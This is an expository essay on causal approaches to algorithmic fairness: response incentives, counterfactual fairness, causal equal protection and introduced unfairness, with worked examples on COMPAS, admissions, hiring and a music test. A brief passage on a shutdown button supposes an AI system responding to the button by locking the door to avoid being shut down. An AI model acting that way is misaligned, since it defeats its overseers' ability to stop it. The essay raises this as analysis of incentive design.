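Nilforoshan and colleagues had already suggested adding a bonus for one group in 2022, but they left its size to whoever was balancing graduation against diversity. Value-of-information fairness determines the size, but only after someone has chosen the essential features. Here that choice determined whether the department's objective was fair, and Jørgensen and colleagues made it by considering which policies each option would encourage. They acknowledge that human intuition is the final test of a fairness definition. That seems reasonable, but it means that two people who disagree about the right bonus may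 end up disagreeing about the essential features instead.

The same issue arises in their one example with real data, which concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They train their own model on data released by the news organisation ProPublica, with COMPAS's score as one of the inputs. The utility is the negative squared error of the predicted risk, and the essential feature is whether the charge was a misdemeanor or a felony. Knowing a defendant's race improves predictions even when the charge is known, so plain accuracy is an unfair utility by this standard. They fix this by adding a penalty proportional to the predicted risk of each African-American defendant.

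Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the mean predicted risk falls from 0.56 to 0.44 for African-American defendants and stays at 0.43 for white defendants. The mean squared error rises from 0.205 to 0.215. Giving every defendant the same prediction would produce an error of 0.250.

Because the original utility is a squared error, the best prediction for an African-American defendant is p − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where p is the defendant's probability of reoffending and λ is the size of the penalty. The average λ was 0.27, so the repair lowers nearly every African-American defendant's predicted risk by about 0.13, whatever their age or criminal record. On average, the new predictions will be too low for this group, at least as forecasts of recorded reoffending. People who think the records are biased may welcome that. Anyone who also considers the number of prior offences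 legitimate would add it to the essential features, and might well arrive at a different penalty.

### Fair utilities and poor data

Once the utility is fair, Jørgensen and colleagues recommend the policy that maximises it given the available information, provided that each variable the policy uses improves the expected utility. Without this condition, a university that knew only applicants' gender and expected men and women to be equally able could admit only men and still maximise expected utility if the average applicant was exactly on the borderline.

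The recommended policy may use the sensitive attribute. For example, if grades equal ability plus a fixed bonus for one group, and ability minus the same amount for the other, the best policy subtracts the bonus and adds back the deduction. A policy without access to group membership could not make this correction. Using the attribute also distinguishes the approach from criteria that require the decision to stay the same under a counterfactual change of group.

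Correcting the grades is harder when they are less reliable for one group. In another example, ability has the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the university wants students whose ability is above 1. Grades equal ability plus random noise, with variance 1 for the majority and 2 for a small minority. A noisier grade is weaker evidence of ability, so an applicant's expected ability is half their grade in the majority and a third of their grade in the minority. The best policy therefore admits majority applicants with grades of at least 2 and minority applicants with grades of at least 3. This admits about 7.9% of the majority and 4.2% of the minority, although the groups are equally able and the utility is fair.

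Jørgensen and colleagues agree that this policy seems unfair, but they don't think the usual constraints improve it. To equalise admission rates, the university would have to admit minority applicants it expects to fall short or reject majority applicants it expects to be good enough. Another constraint requires that equally able applicants have the same chance of admission whatever their group. If the university uses a grade cutoff for each group, the best policy that meets this requirement admits nobody. By adding random noise to the majority's grades, the university could meet the requirement and still admit some applicants, but this would make its decisions about the majority worse without helping the minority.

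They conclude that a fair utility is necessary but not sufficient for a fair policy, and that the university should try to make the minority's grades more accurate. They also say they know of no case where their approach recommends an intuitively unfair policy while an existing criterion would pick an intuitively fair one. Most of the cases they consider are thought experiments they constructed and judged themselves, so the lack of a known counterexample is fairly weak evidence that such cases are rare.

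## Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed another definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their race, gender or other sensitive attribute been different. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues worked out when maximising utility forces a decision maker to violate this definition.

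Write A for the sensitive attribute and D for the decision. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every possible set of observations, every actual value a of the attribute, every alternative value a′ and every decision d,

P(D_{a′} = d | observations, A = a) = P(D = d | observations, A = a)

The right side is the probability of decision d for a person as they are. The left side is the probability that the policy would have made the same decision if that person's attribute had been a′. Computing the left side takes three steps, which are abduction, intervention and prediction. The intervention can also change variables that the attribute affects. If race affects which school people attend, for example, changing an applicant's race may also change their school, and the policy then judges them as an applicant from the new school.

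The definition applies to each individual. Kusner and colleagues considered requiring only that the attribute have no effect on average, but a policy could pass that test while discriminating strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half.

Hiding a protected attribute from the decision maker doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, and it can even cause unfairness. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that sees only X will overcharge the group. An insurer that also sees A can calculate U = X − A and charge for aggressiveness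 alone. If a driver's race were different, X and A would change by the same amount, so the premium would stay the same.

### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision for at least one setting of the exogenous variables. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. If some optimal policy does not respond to X, an agent can ignore X without losing any utility.

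A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. The minimal reduction of the grade predictor's graph keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade but not the link from gender. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race and on high school, but not on gender.

Soundness follows from the earlier result that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, then X cannot affect the decision under this policy.

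To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. In the simplest case, X affects one requisite observation W. Let S be a fair draw from +1 and −1 that the agent can't see, and let the utility be D times S, where D is the agent's decision. Let X always be 1, and let W be X times S. An optimal agent copies W and gets a utility of 1 every time. If X is set to 0, W becomes 0 whatever S is, so the agent has no information about S, and D times S averages 0. Since the decision always matched S before, it must have changed in at least some cases, whatever the policy does when W is 0. For paths with colliders, the construction uses the same products of random signs as the proof for value of information.

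X is always 1 in this model, so an agent would learn nothing from observing it. X therefore has no value of information, even though it has a response incentive.

As with other incentives, a graph may admit a response incentive that a particular model lacks. When the car insurer sees both race and the taste for red cars, both observations are requisite, and race has two paths to the premium. With the equation above, the two effects cancel and the best premium doesn't respond to race, but with other equations the effects might not cancel.

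### When every optimal policy is unfair

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

In one half of the proof, there is no response incentive, so some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. That policy is therefore counterfactually fair.

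The other half has to account for random choices. Suppose a university flips a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Each applicant would have a 50% chance of admission regardless of gender, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but for any given coin result, changing an applicant's gender reverses the decision. If this policy is optimal, admission and rejection must be equally good, because otherwise the university would do better by always choosing one of them. Any fair optimal policy can be replaced by one that considers the decisions the original might have made and always takes the first in some fixed order. The new policy is also optimal. Because the original policy is fair, changing the attribute doesn't change which decisions it might have made, so the new policy doesn't respond to the attribute, and there is no response incentive.

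Kusner and colleagues had already given a simpler graphical test. They showed that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the sensitive attribute. A decision can therefore be unfair only if the attribute is one of its ancestors in the graph. Race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so by this test the predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The response incentive criterion shows that an optimal predictor may have to depend on race but never has to depend on gender.

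An optimal predictor could still depend on gender by accident. If some applicants are equally likely to get a high or a low grade, it can predict high grades for the men among them and low grades for the women without losing accuracy. The theorem guarantees that a fair optimal policy exists, but training may not find it.

Carey and colleagues compare the tests on a model that predicts car accidents from a person's marital status and address. In their imaginary population, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. Age affects accidents, but neither age nor anything it influences is an input to the model. Marital status is unrelated to all of these.

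| Attribute | Ancestor of the prediction? | Response incentive possible? | Value of information possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | No | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No | No |
| Race | Yes | Yes | No |

They suggest combining the last two columns, so that a system counts as having an incentive to be unfair only if the same attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. They were responding to the criticism that counterfactual fairness condemns too many decisions, including those that race affects only through a feature that seems reasonable to use. No attribute in the table has both properties, so the accident model passes this combined test.

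That verdict is doubtful in their own example. Race influences where people live, and address predicts which accidents are recorded, not how well anyone drives, so the model would assign some people more risk merely because of where they live. The combined test also has the same weakness as value of information when there are perfect proxies, because adding race as an input would not improve a model whose other inputs already reveal it.

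### A worked example

A constructed example shows how large these effects can be. It uses the same graph as the grade predictor, but grades are numbers and the predictor minimises mean squared error. The two racial groups are equally large, and 80% of applicants in the first group attended the better school, compared with 40% in the second. Students from the better school average 70 at university, and those from the other school average 60.

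If the predictor has the school as an input, it predicts 70 or 60. The average prediction is 68 for the first group (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60) and 64 for the second, a gap of 4 points. Race has a response incentive. At least 40% of applicants would have gone to the other school if their race had been different, and their predictions would each have changed by 10 points.

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the response incentive by withholding the applicant's school from the predictor. The predictor then predicts 66 for everyone, the average for all applicants, and the gap disappears. But its mean squared error rises by 24, because the prediction is 4 points too low for the 60% from the better school and 6 points too high for the rest (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36).

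If the predictor is now given each applicant's race, it will predict 68 for the first group and 64 for the second, which reduces the squared error by 4 and brings back the 4-point gap. Adding race would not have reduced the error if the predictor already had access to the school.

| | School visible | School withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70 or 60 | 66 for everyone |
| Gap between group averages | 4 | 0 |
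| Extra squared error | 0 | 24 |
| Response incentive on race | Yes | No |
| Reduction in error from learning race | 0 | 4 |

In both columns, therefore, race has either value of information or a response incentive, but not both. With the school visible, race affects the predictions even though knowing it would not improve them. Withholding the school makes the predictions independent of race but gives the predictor an incentive to infer it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may gain access to a sensitive attribute through unexpected correlations with its other inputs, and recommend checking value of information to catch this early. If someone later added applicants' postcodes to the data, for example, the predictor might use them to recover part of the gap.

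The group gap can also hide individual effects. If half of each group had attended the better school, the average predictions would be equal, which satisfies a common requirement called demographic parity. Even then, it could be true that every applicant would have attended the other school if their race had been different, which would have changed every prediction by 10 points. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes an earlier paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, and this example supports the distinction. Because nothing in the grade predictor's graph affects race, a counterfactually fair predictor must treat the two groups alike on average, but equal averages don't make it counterfactually fair.

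### The shutdown button

Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that the system shuts down when someone presses the button. A university, however, would want to avoid a response incentive on race. The criterion identifies whether optimal decisions can depend on a variable, but its user has to judge whether that dependence is desirable.

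A graph can rule out a response incentive but not establish one, so the criterion is more useful for preventing a response than for securing one. Even if the minimal reduction has a path from the button to the decision, the system might do just as well by ignoring the button. A system with a response incentive may also respond in a way the designers didn't want, because the definition requires only that the decision change. For example, the system might lock the door when someone presses the button.

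### Changing a person's race

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has objected that race is not a variable one can switch while holding the rest of a person fixed. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 paper by her and Lily Hu on the difficulty of specifying what it would mean to change someone's race, for example from white to Black. Heckerman and Shachter had a similar worry about interventions on sex.

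Counterfactual fairness allows everything downstream of race to change with it, rather than holding the rest of the person fixed, so the modeller has to decide what is downstream. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, note that changing someone's race would probably change other characteristics too, since race is embedded in the structure of society in complex ways. If some of these characteristics are part of what it means to belong to a race in that society, an arrow from race to them wrongly represents them as effects.

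Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions. Each might be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For instance, researchers have randomised the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Nilforoshan and colleagues also suggest that studying perceived race can sometimes avoid the difficulty.

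Perceived race does not help with the grade predictor, though. The predictor does not take names as input, and changing what anyone believes about an applicant's race at the time of the prediction would not change the prediction. Race affects the prediction through the applicant's schooling years earlier. A defender of counterfactual fairness would therefore need to name the specific interventions that the shorthand covers, such as changing where the applicant's family was able to live. The response incentive criterion applies to such a variable just as it does to race, so an analyst who accepts the objection can still use the criterion.

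A related problem is that nobody can check a claim about what would have happened to a particular applicant. In the worked example, at least 40% of applicants would have attended the other school if their race had been different, but the data are compatible with any share up to 80%. The higher figure would mean that 60% of applicants would have attended the better school only as members of the first group, and 20% only as members of the second. Kusner and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind such claims are generally unfalsifiable, even with data from experiments on every variable, and that modellers should treat them as provisional. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the same four researchers defend the approach because it makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. This makes them easier to criticise, but it doesn't help anyone choose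 between models that fit the same data.

### The cost of counterfactual fairness

In an experiment by Kusner and colleagues, making a predictor counterfactually fair reduced its accuracy only a little. They predicted students' first-year grades at law school, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American schools. A predictor that used race, sex, entrance exam scores and earlier grades had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and removing race and sex raised it to 0.894. A counterfactually fair predictor, which used only the part of the scores and earlier grades that race and sex didn't explain, had an error of 0.918.

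Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that the loss is often far greater. They simulate a college with 100,000 applicants, whose race affects their educational opportunities and, through these, their test scores. The college sees each applicant's race and test score. The decision makers all want admitted students to graduate, but they differ in how much they also value admitting students from the disadvantaged group. For each causal definition of fairness in the simulation, the best policy that satisfies it produces both fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than some other available policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this holds for counterfactual fairness, and for several other definitions, under almost every distribution of applicants that meets some mild conditions.

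In their simulation, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores. The worked example with two schools shows why. Suppose the university sees race and school, and take the applicants with the highest chance of admission, such as first-group applicants from the better school. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average of the chances they would have had as members of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does. As members of the second group, these applicants might have attended either school, so second-group applicants from both schools must have the same high chance. The same reasoning applied to those second-group applicants shows that first-group applicants from the other school must have it too.

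Now suppose the university has 50 places for 100 applicants, 50 from each group. A lottery admits an average of 25 students from the second group, and the students it admits have an expected grade of 66. The university could instead admit 30 students from the second group (all 20 from the better school and 10 of the 30 from the other school) and 20 from the first group, all from the better school. The expected grade would then be 68.

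Everyone who wants high grades and more students from the second group prefers this policy to the lottery, but not every applicant does. The ten first-group applicants from the worse school had a 50% chance of admission in the lottery and have none under this policy. For second-group applicants from the same school, the chance falls from 50% to 33%. The result also wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that race should make no difference to an individual's chances, whatever the effect on grades and diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues show what decision makers give up in grades and diversity by following this principle, but their proof that it is dominated assumes decision makers who don't hold it.

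The conclusion that only a lottery is fair also depends on how race affects the observations. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if changing race would shift every applicant's test score by the same amount, the college could use a different cutoff for each group and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues made this kind of assumption for their law school predictor, so it could still use scores and grades. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform shifts are rare in practice, and they are probably right about test scores. But the same data could fit models with or without uniform shifts, so a college might be unable to find out whether it can use test scores at all and still be counterfactually fair.

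They would rather drop the constraint and include the preference for diversity in the utility function, although they acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate the effects of decisions and find out what people value. Using response incentives doesn't commit anyone to either side. A university can learn that its objective makes predictions depend on race and still decide that this is acceptable. Everitt and colleagues add that one could analyze any other definition of fairness in the same way, by checking whether every optimal policy violates it.

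### Causes and effects of the outcome

Di Bello and colleagues think a causal definition should replace the usual comparison of error rates, but they consider counterfactual fairness too broad. They study criminal trials. Suppose a jury is biased against Black defendants, and prosecutors bring weaker cases against Black people than against white people, so more of the Black defendants are clearly innocent. The two biases can cancel, so innocent defendants of both races are wrongly convicted at the same rate. Comparing error rates would miss the jury's bias, but a counterfactual test would detect it, because the jury would have treated a Black defendant better if the defendant were white.

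Di Bello and colleagues think counterfactual fairness gives the wrong result when race affects the verdict only by affecting whether the defendant committed the crime. Suppose discrimination leaves members of a minority with lower incomes, and poverty leads some of them to commit burglary. A court convicts one of these burglars because of footprints at the scene. If he had belonged to the majority, he would have been less likely to commit the crime and so less likely to be convicted. The verdict is counterfactually unfair, but Di Bello and colleagues don't think he has a legitimate complaint against the court, even though he may have one against society.

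They distinguish diagnostic evidence such as footprints, which the crime causes, from predictive evidence such as a low income, which may be a cause of crime. Their alternative, *causal equal protection*, holds the facts of the case fixed. Write C = 1 for a conviction and Y = 0 for innocence. The principle requires that

P(C = 1 | do(A = a, Y = 0)) be the same for every value a of the sensitive attribute.

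An innocent person's risk of conviction must not depend on their race. A court that convicts people partly because they are poor violates this principle if race affects income, but a court that relies on footprints does not, provided that race affects the footprints only through the crime.

The grade predictor fails this test too. High school is a cause of the grade, so fixing the grade doesn't affect which school an applicant attended, and in the worked example the average predictions remain 68 and 64. A system that marks exams would pass if the answers depended only on what the student knew, even if race had affected the student's education. The response incentive criterion does not distinguish between the two systems, because in both a path leads from race to a requisite observation.

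The principle sometimes requires a court to take race into account. Suppose segregation leads more Black people to live near high-crime areas, so witnesses more often see innocent Black people close to a crime scene. Di Bello and colleagues say the court should give such testimony less weight against Black defendants, much as the car insurer subtracts the effect of race from the taste for red cars. They support the principle mainly by checking it against intuitions about stylised cases, and they leave open how far it applies outside criminal trials.

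## How fair training labels can lead to unfair predictions

Causal equal protection compares people who had the same outcome. Another approach compares the gap between groups in a model's predictions with the gap in their actual outcomes. Unfair data can make a model unfair, but a model can also widen a gap that exists in its training labels (the outcomes it learns to predict), or create one where the labels have none. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness and use influence diagrams to work out when a training setup rewards it.

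### Measuring what the model adds

Write A for the sensitive attribute, a₀ for a baseline group and a₁ for a marginalised group. The average total variation of a variable V is the difference between the two groups' averages:

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀)

Introduced total variation (ITV) compares the size of this gap in the predictions Ŷ with its size in the labels Y:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

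If ITV is positive, the gap between the groups is larger in the model's predictions than in the labels. In the worked example with two schools, the groups' grades differ by 4 points on average. The predictions of a model that uses the school as an input also differ by 4 points, so its ITV is 0, while a model that predicts 66 for everyone has an ITV of −4. A perfectly accurate predictor always has an ITV of 0, however unjust the gap in the labels is. ITV also does not depend on which group the gap favours. If the labels favoured men by 5 points and the predictions favoured women by 5, it would again be 0.

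The main example in the paper is a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether an applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. Gender affects the choice of degree, with 80% of the men and 20% of the women having studied maths. Degree has a slight effect on the test result, with 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates passing. The best predictions depend on the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. Under squared error, the model should predict each applicant's probability of passing. Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, it should predict whichever result is more likely.

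| | Share who pass | Prediction, squared error | Prediction, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths graduates | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Statistics graduates | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Average for men | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.8 |
| Average for women | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.2 |
| Gap | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| ITV | | 0 | 0.588 |

With zero-one loss, a gap of about one percentage point becomes a gap of 60 percentage points. The model gains little accuracy in return. It is right 51% of the time, compared with 50% if it predicted a pass for everyone.

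The grade predictor has the same problem, because its utility is also accuracy. With the invented numbers, 74% of the first racial group and 26% of the second get high grades, a gap of 0.48. The best policy predicts high grades for everyone from a strong school, who make up 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The gap in predictions is 0.60, so the ITV is 0.12.

### The graphical criterion

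A badly trained model can introduce a gap in almost any setting, so Ashurst and colleagues ask when there is an incentive to introduce one, meaning that *every* optimal predictor has a positive ITV. They prove that a graph admits this incentive if and only if at least one requisite observation is d-connected to the sensitive attribute without conditioning on any other variables.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no requisite observation is d-connected to the attribute. The requisite observations are then independent of the attribute, and some optimal predictor uses only them. Its average prediction is the same for both groups, so it can't have widened any gap in the labels.

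For the other direction, Ashurst and colleagues construct a model with positive ITV for every graph that meets the condition. If the path from the observation to the label follows the arrows, their model is a more extreme version of the hiring example. The attribute and the observation always have the same value, 0 or 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.49 when that value is 0, and with probability 0.51 when it is 1. The best prediction under zero-one loss copies the observation, so the average prediction differs by 1 between the groups, while the average label differs by only 0.02.

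A different construction applies to paths such as A → W ← S → Y, where the predictor observes only W. Let S be +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, let the label Y equal S, and let W be A times S. For people with A = 1, W equals S, so the predictions are always correct and average 0.2, like the labels. For people with A = 0, W is always 0, so the best prediction is always +1. The labels have the same distribution in both groups, but the ITV is 0.8 because the predictor can infer the label from W in only one group.

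This criterion is easier to meet than the one for response incentives, which requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision. Suppose a family's country of origin affects both an applicant's religion and the school they attend, and the school is a requisite observation. If religion affects nothing in the diagram, an optimal predictor does not have to respond to it. But religion and school are d-connected through their common cause, so an optimal predictor may still have to widen the gap between religious groups. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that most realistic graphs will meet the criterion, so it can seldom rule out introduced unfairness.

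### Choosing a better loss function

Squared error removed the problem in the hiring example, and Ashurst and colleagues examine when a loss function does so in general. A loss function is *P-admissible* if predicting the expected label given the observations is optimal. Squared error and cross-entropy, a common loss for models that output probabilities, are P-admissible, but zero-one loss is not.

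With a P-admissible loss, a graph can admit an incentive for positive ITV only if the sensitive attribute is not one of the observations and is d-connected to the utility given the observations. Together, these two further conditions are the graphical test for whether the attribute could have value of information.

The proof is short. Suppose the predictor already sees the attribute, or would learn nothing about the label from seeing it. Then, for each group a,

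E(Ŷ | a) = E(E(Y | observations) | a) = E(E(Y | observations, a) | a) = E(Y | a)

The predictor outputs the expected label given its observations, and adding the attribute to those observations doesn't change that expectation. Averaging over everyone in a group therefore gives an average prediction equal to the group's average label, so the gap between the groups' average predictions equals the gap between their average labels.

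In the hiring example, gender is connected to the test result only through the degree, which the model sees, so gender has no value of information and squared error is enough. The same is true of race in the grade predictor.

A corollary is that no graph admits an incentive for positive ITV if the predictor has the sensitive attribute as an input and the loss is P-admissible. The car insurer that corrects for race is a linear example, but the corollary also holds for nonlinear relationships.

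### The music test

In the hiring example, the model can reproduce the label gap without seeing gender. The paper's other example, which it adapts from earlier work by Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, concerns a case where it can't. Students take a test at the start of a music course and another at the end, and a model predicts the final result from the first. Most of the diagram is one line:

gender → first test ← aptitude → final test

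Half of the students are women, and half of each gender have high aptitude. The final test is passed by 95% of students with high aptitude and 5% of the rest, so men and women pass at the same rate. The first test is biased, because every man with high aptitude passes it but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each gender pass it.

The first test is a collider, so gender becomes informative about aptitude once the model is given the result. A man who failed certainly has low aptitude, but a woman who failed may be able, because the test wrongly fails some able women. Gender therefore has value of information, and the graph meets all the conditions for positive ITV even with squared error.

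The optimal predictions under squared error follow from the stated probabilities:

| | Share of their gender | Gender hidden | Gender visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the first test | 52.5% | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Men who failed it | 47.5% | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who passed it | 47.5% | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Women who failed it | 52.5% | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | | 0.520 | 0.500 |
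| Average for women | | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| ITV | | 0.04 | 0 |

If gender is hidden from the model, for example, its prediction for students who passed the first test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, because 95% of them have high aptitude. Under zero-one loss, the model predicts that everyone will repeat their first result, which gives an ITV of 0.05.

One entry here differs from the table that Ashurst and colleagues published, which has 0.01 instead of 0.05 for men who failed when gender is visible. The 0.01 must be an error, because it would reduce the average for men to 0.481, and the ITV would no longer be 0. Some electronic copies of the paper also have 0.703 for women who passed when gender is hidden, but a predictor without access to gender has to give these women the same 0.905 as the men who passed.

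### Who gains and who loses

Adding gender makes the averages equal, but it lowers some people's predictions. The prediction for women who passed the first test drops from 0.905 to 0.903, because a pass is slightly weaker evidence of high aptitude for women than for men. Ashurst and colleagues point out that able women who passed might think this unfair, even though women who failed gain more than enough to offset it. They don't mention the men who failed, whose prediction falls much further, from 0.095 to 0.050. The lower prediction is accurate, though, because all of these men have low aptitude.

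The correction looks worse when we compare students of equal aptitude. Among students with high aptitude, the average prediction is 0.824 for women and 0.905 for men when gender is hidden, and 0.826 and 0.907 when it is visible, so the gap of 0.08 remains. Among students with low aptitude, both genders average 0.136 when gender is hidden, but women average 0.174 and men 0.093 when it is visible. The ITV is 0 because this new gap in favour of women with low aptitude cancels the old gap against women with high aptitude.

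The model can't do better with this data, because it can't distinguish the able women who failed the test from the other women who failed. More than 90% of the women who failed have low aptitude, and they receive most of the benefit. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a similar problem with noisy grades, and the remedy is also similar. Replacing the biased test would help the able women, whereas adjusting for gender mainly corrects the average.

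### When the answer must be yes or no

The corollary also doesn't help if the system has to accept or reject people. A designer might train a model with squared error and then accept everyone whose prediction is at least 0.5. These decisions are the same ones that zero-one loss would have produced. In the music test, the predictions for all students who passed the first test are above the threshold and those for all who failed are below it, whether or not the model has gender as an input, so the ITV of the decisions is 0.05 in both cases.

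Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give an even simpler example. A company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and it trains a model to predict these decisions from gender alone. The best prediction is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women. Plecko and Bareinboim attribute 2 points of this 100-point gap to the earlier hiring and 98 to the threshold.

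They calculate the threshold's share from what they call the *margin complement*, the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. A woman's margin complement is −0.49 and a man's is 0.49, and the difference between them is the 98 points. They also prove that, under suitable causal assumptions, the score that minimizes squared error has the same disparities as the outcome along each type of causal route they consider. This result resembles the corollary but is more detailed, since averages could match even if the disparities along individual routes differed.

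Their method also detects the effect in real data on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The rule they test gives the most acute care to the half of patients with the highest predicted risk of death or a long stay. On every type of route, the cutoff pushes the racial gap in the same direction as the underlying outcome does. They also find that a 50% cutoff widens racial differences in the COMPAS data.

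Similar amplification can occur without any sensitive attribute. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier may predict the more common class more often than it occurs, especially when its inputs barely distinguish the classes. If 60% of applicants pass a test and nothing else is known about them, the most accurate guess is that everyone passes.

Ashurst and colleagues suggest randomising, so that an applicant with a prediction of 0.9 is accepted with probability 0.9. The group averages then still match the corollary. But in the music test with gender visible, randomising would reduce the share of correct decisions from 90.5% to about 83%, and two people with identical records could get different answers. A designer can avoid this choice if the output doesn't need to be yes or no. For example, an insurer predicting how much to pay a customer can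 use the prediction directly.

### Hiding the attribute from the model

The corollary conflicts with *fairness through unawareness*, the common idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use race or gender as an input. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, give two reasons to reject this idea. Other inputs often reveal race or gender anyway, and using race or gender can make a model fairer, particularly when the same input means different things for different groups, as the first music test does.

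Legal rules often favour unawareness, however. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including *disparate treatment*, which Plecko and Bareinboim interpret causally as a ban on direct effects of a protected attribute on the outcome. Giving a model the applicant's gender creates such an effect, because a man and a woman with the same failed test now receive predictions of 0.050 and 0.136. Congress also amended Title VII in 1991 to forbid employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex. An employer that used the music model to hire musicians might well violate that rule, even though the adjustment corrects a bias in the test.

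*Disparate impact* covers practices that produce large differences between groups, even if they don't use the protected attribute. It could cover the model that rejects every statistics graduate. An employer can defend such a practice by showing *business necessity*, which allows it to use information that is relevant to the job even if that information correlates with a protected attribute.

Plecko and Bareinboim propose that regulators distinguish two versions of this defence. Under the weak version, a model may reproduce a difference in the true outcome but may not add to it by applying a cutoff. Under the strong version, it may both reproduce the difference and add to it. For the hiring test, the weak version would permit the gap of 0.012 but not the additional 0.588. The proposal is not existing law, but it matches the distinction behind ITV, and a regulator could apply it without deciding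 whether the original gap was fair.

The conflict with disparate treatment arises only when the sensitive attribute has value of information, because a designer must then choose between using it and risking a larger gap. In the hiring example, a better loss function removes the incentive without using gender. A designer who keeps gender out of the model can still record it to measure ITV, which requires only the two groups' average labels and predictions. If the measured ITV is large, looking for a less biased input seems a better first step than adding gender, because it avoids the legal problem and also helps the able women who failed the first test.

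### Separation and sufficiency

ITV is related to two older fairness criteria that also compare predictions with outcomes. *Separation* requires that predictions be independent of the sensitive attribute given the label:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

If the label and prediction are both binary, people usually call this equalised odds, and it means that both groups have the same rates of false positives and false negatives. *Sufficiency* requires that the label be independent of the attribute given the prediction:

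Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

It means that a given prediction is equally good evidence about the outcome for members of either group.

The public dispute over COMPAS centred on these criteria. As Baer and colleagues recount, ProPublica called the tool unfair because its false positive and false negative rates differed by race. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that the scores were calibrated by race, so a given score meant the same risk for every group. Researchers later proved that, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, no tool can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

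For binary labels and predictions between 0 and 1, Ashurst and colleagues prove that separation rules out positive ITV. A group's average prediction depends on the share of its members with each label and on the average prediction for members with that label. Under separation, the average prediction for people with a given label is the same in both groups. The prediction gap therefore equals the label gap multiplied by the difference between the average predictions for the two labels. That difference is at most 1, so the prediction gap can't be larger than the label gap. When predictions are binary, the same proof with labels and predictions exchanged shows that sufficiency rules out negative ITV.

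*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) had already proved a similar result. It says a model amplifies disparity when the gap between groups in its output is larger than the gap in the attribute that ought to justify the decision. The recorded label may differ from that attribute. Equalised odds rules out amplification if the recorded labels are accurate. A model that gives both groups the same distribution of outputs can't amplify disparity, whether or not the labels are accurate.

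The converse results do not hold. In the hiring example, both versions of the model violate separation, since men who pass are more likely than women who pass to have maths degrees and so to receive higher predictions. Both also satisfy sufficiency, because the degree can be inferred from the prediction, and gender then adds no information about the result. The two criteria therefore don't distinguish a model that slightly lowers the scores of statistics graduates from one that rejects them all, whereas ITV is 0 for the first and 0.588 for the second.

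In the music test, ITV is 0 when gender is visible, but the predictions violate separation. Among students who will pass the final test, women receive an average prediction of 0.793 and men 0.866. Among those who will fail, women average 0.207 and men 0.134. Someone who wants students who perform equally well to be treated equally would not be satisfied with an ITV of 0. However, Baer and colleagues think that equalised odds is misleading, and that the right criterion depends on the case and the kind of information the algorithm uses.

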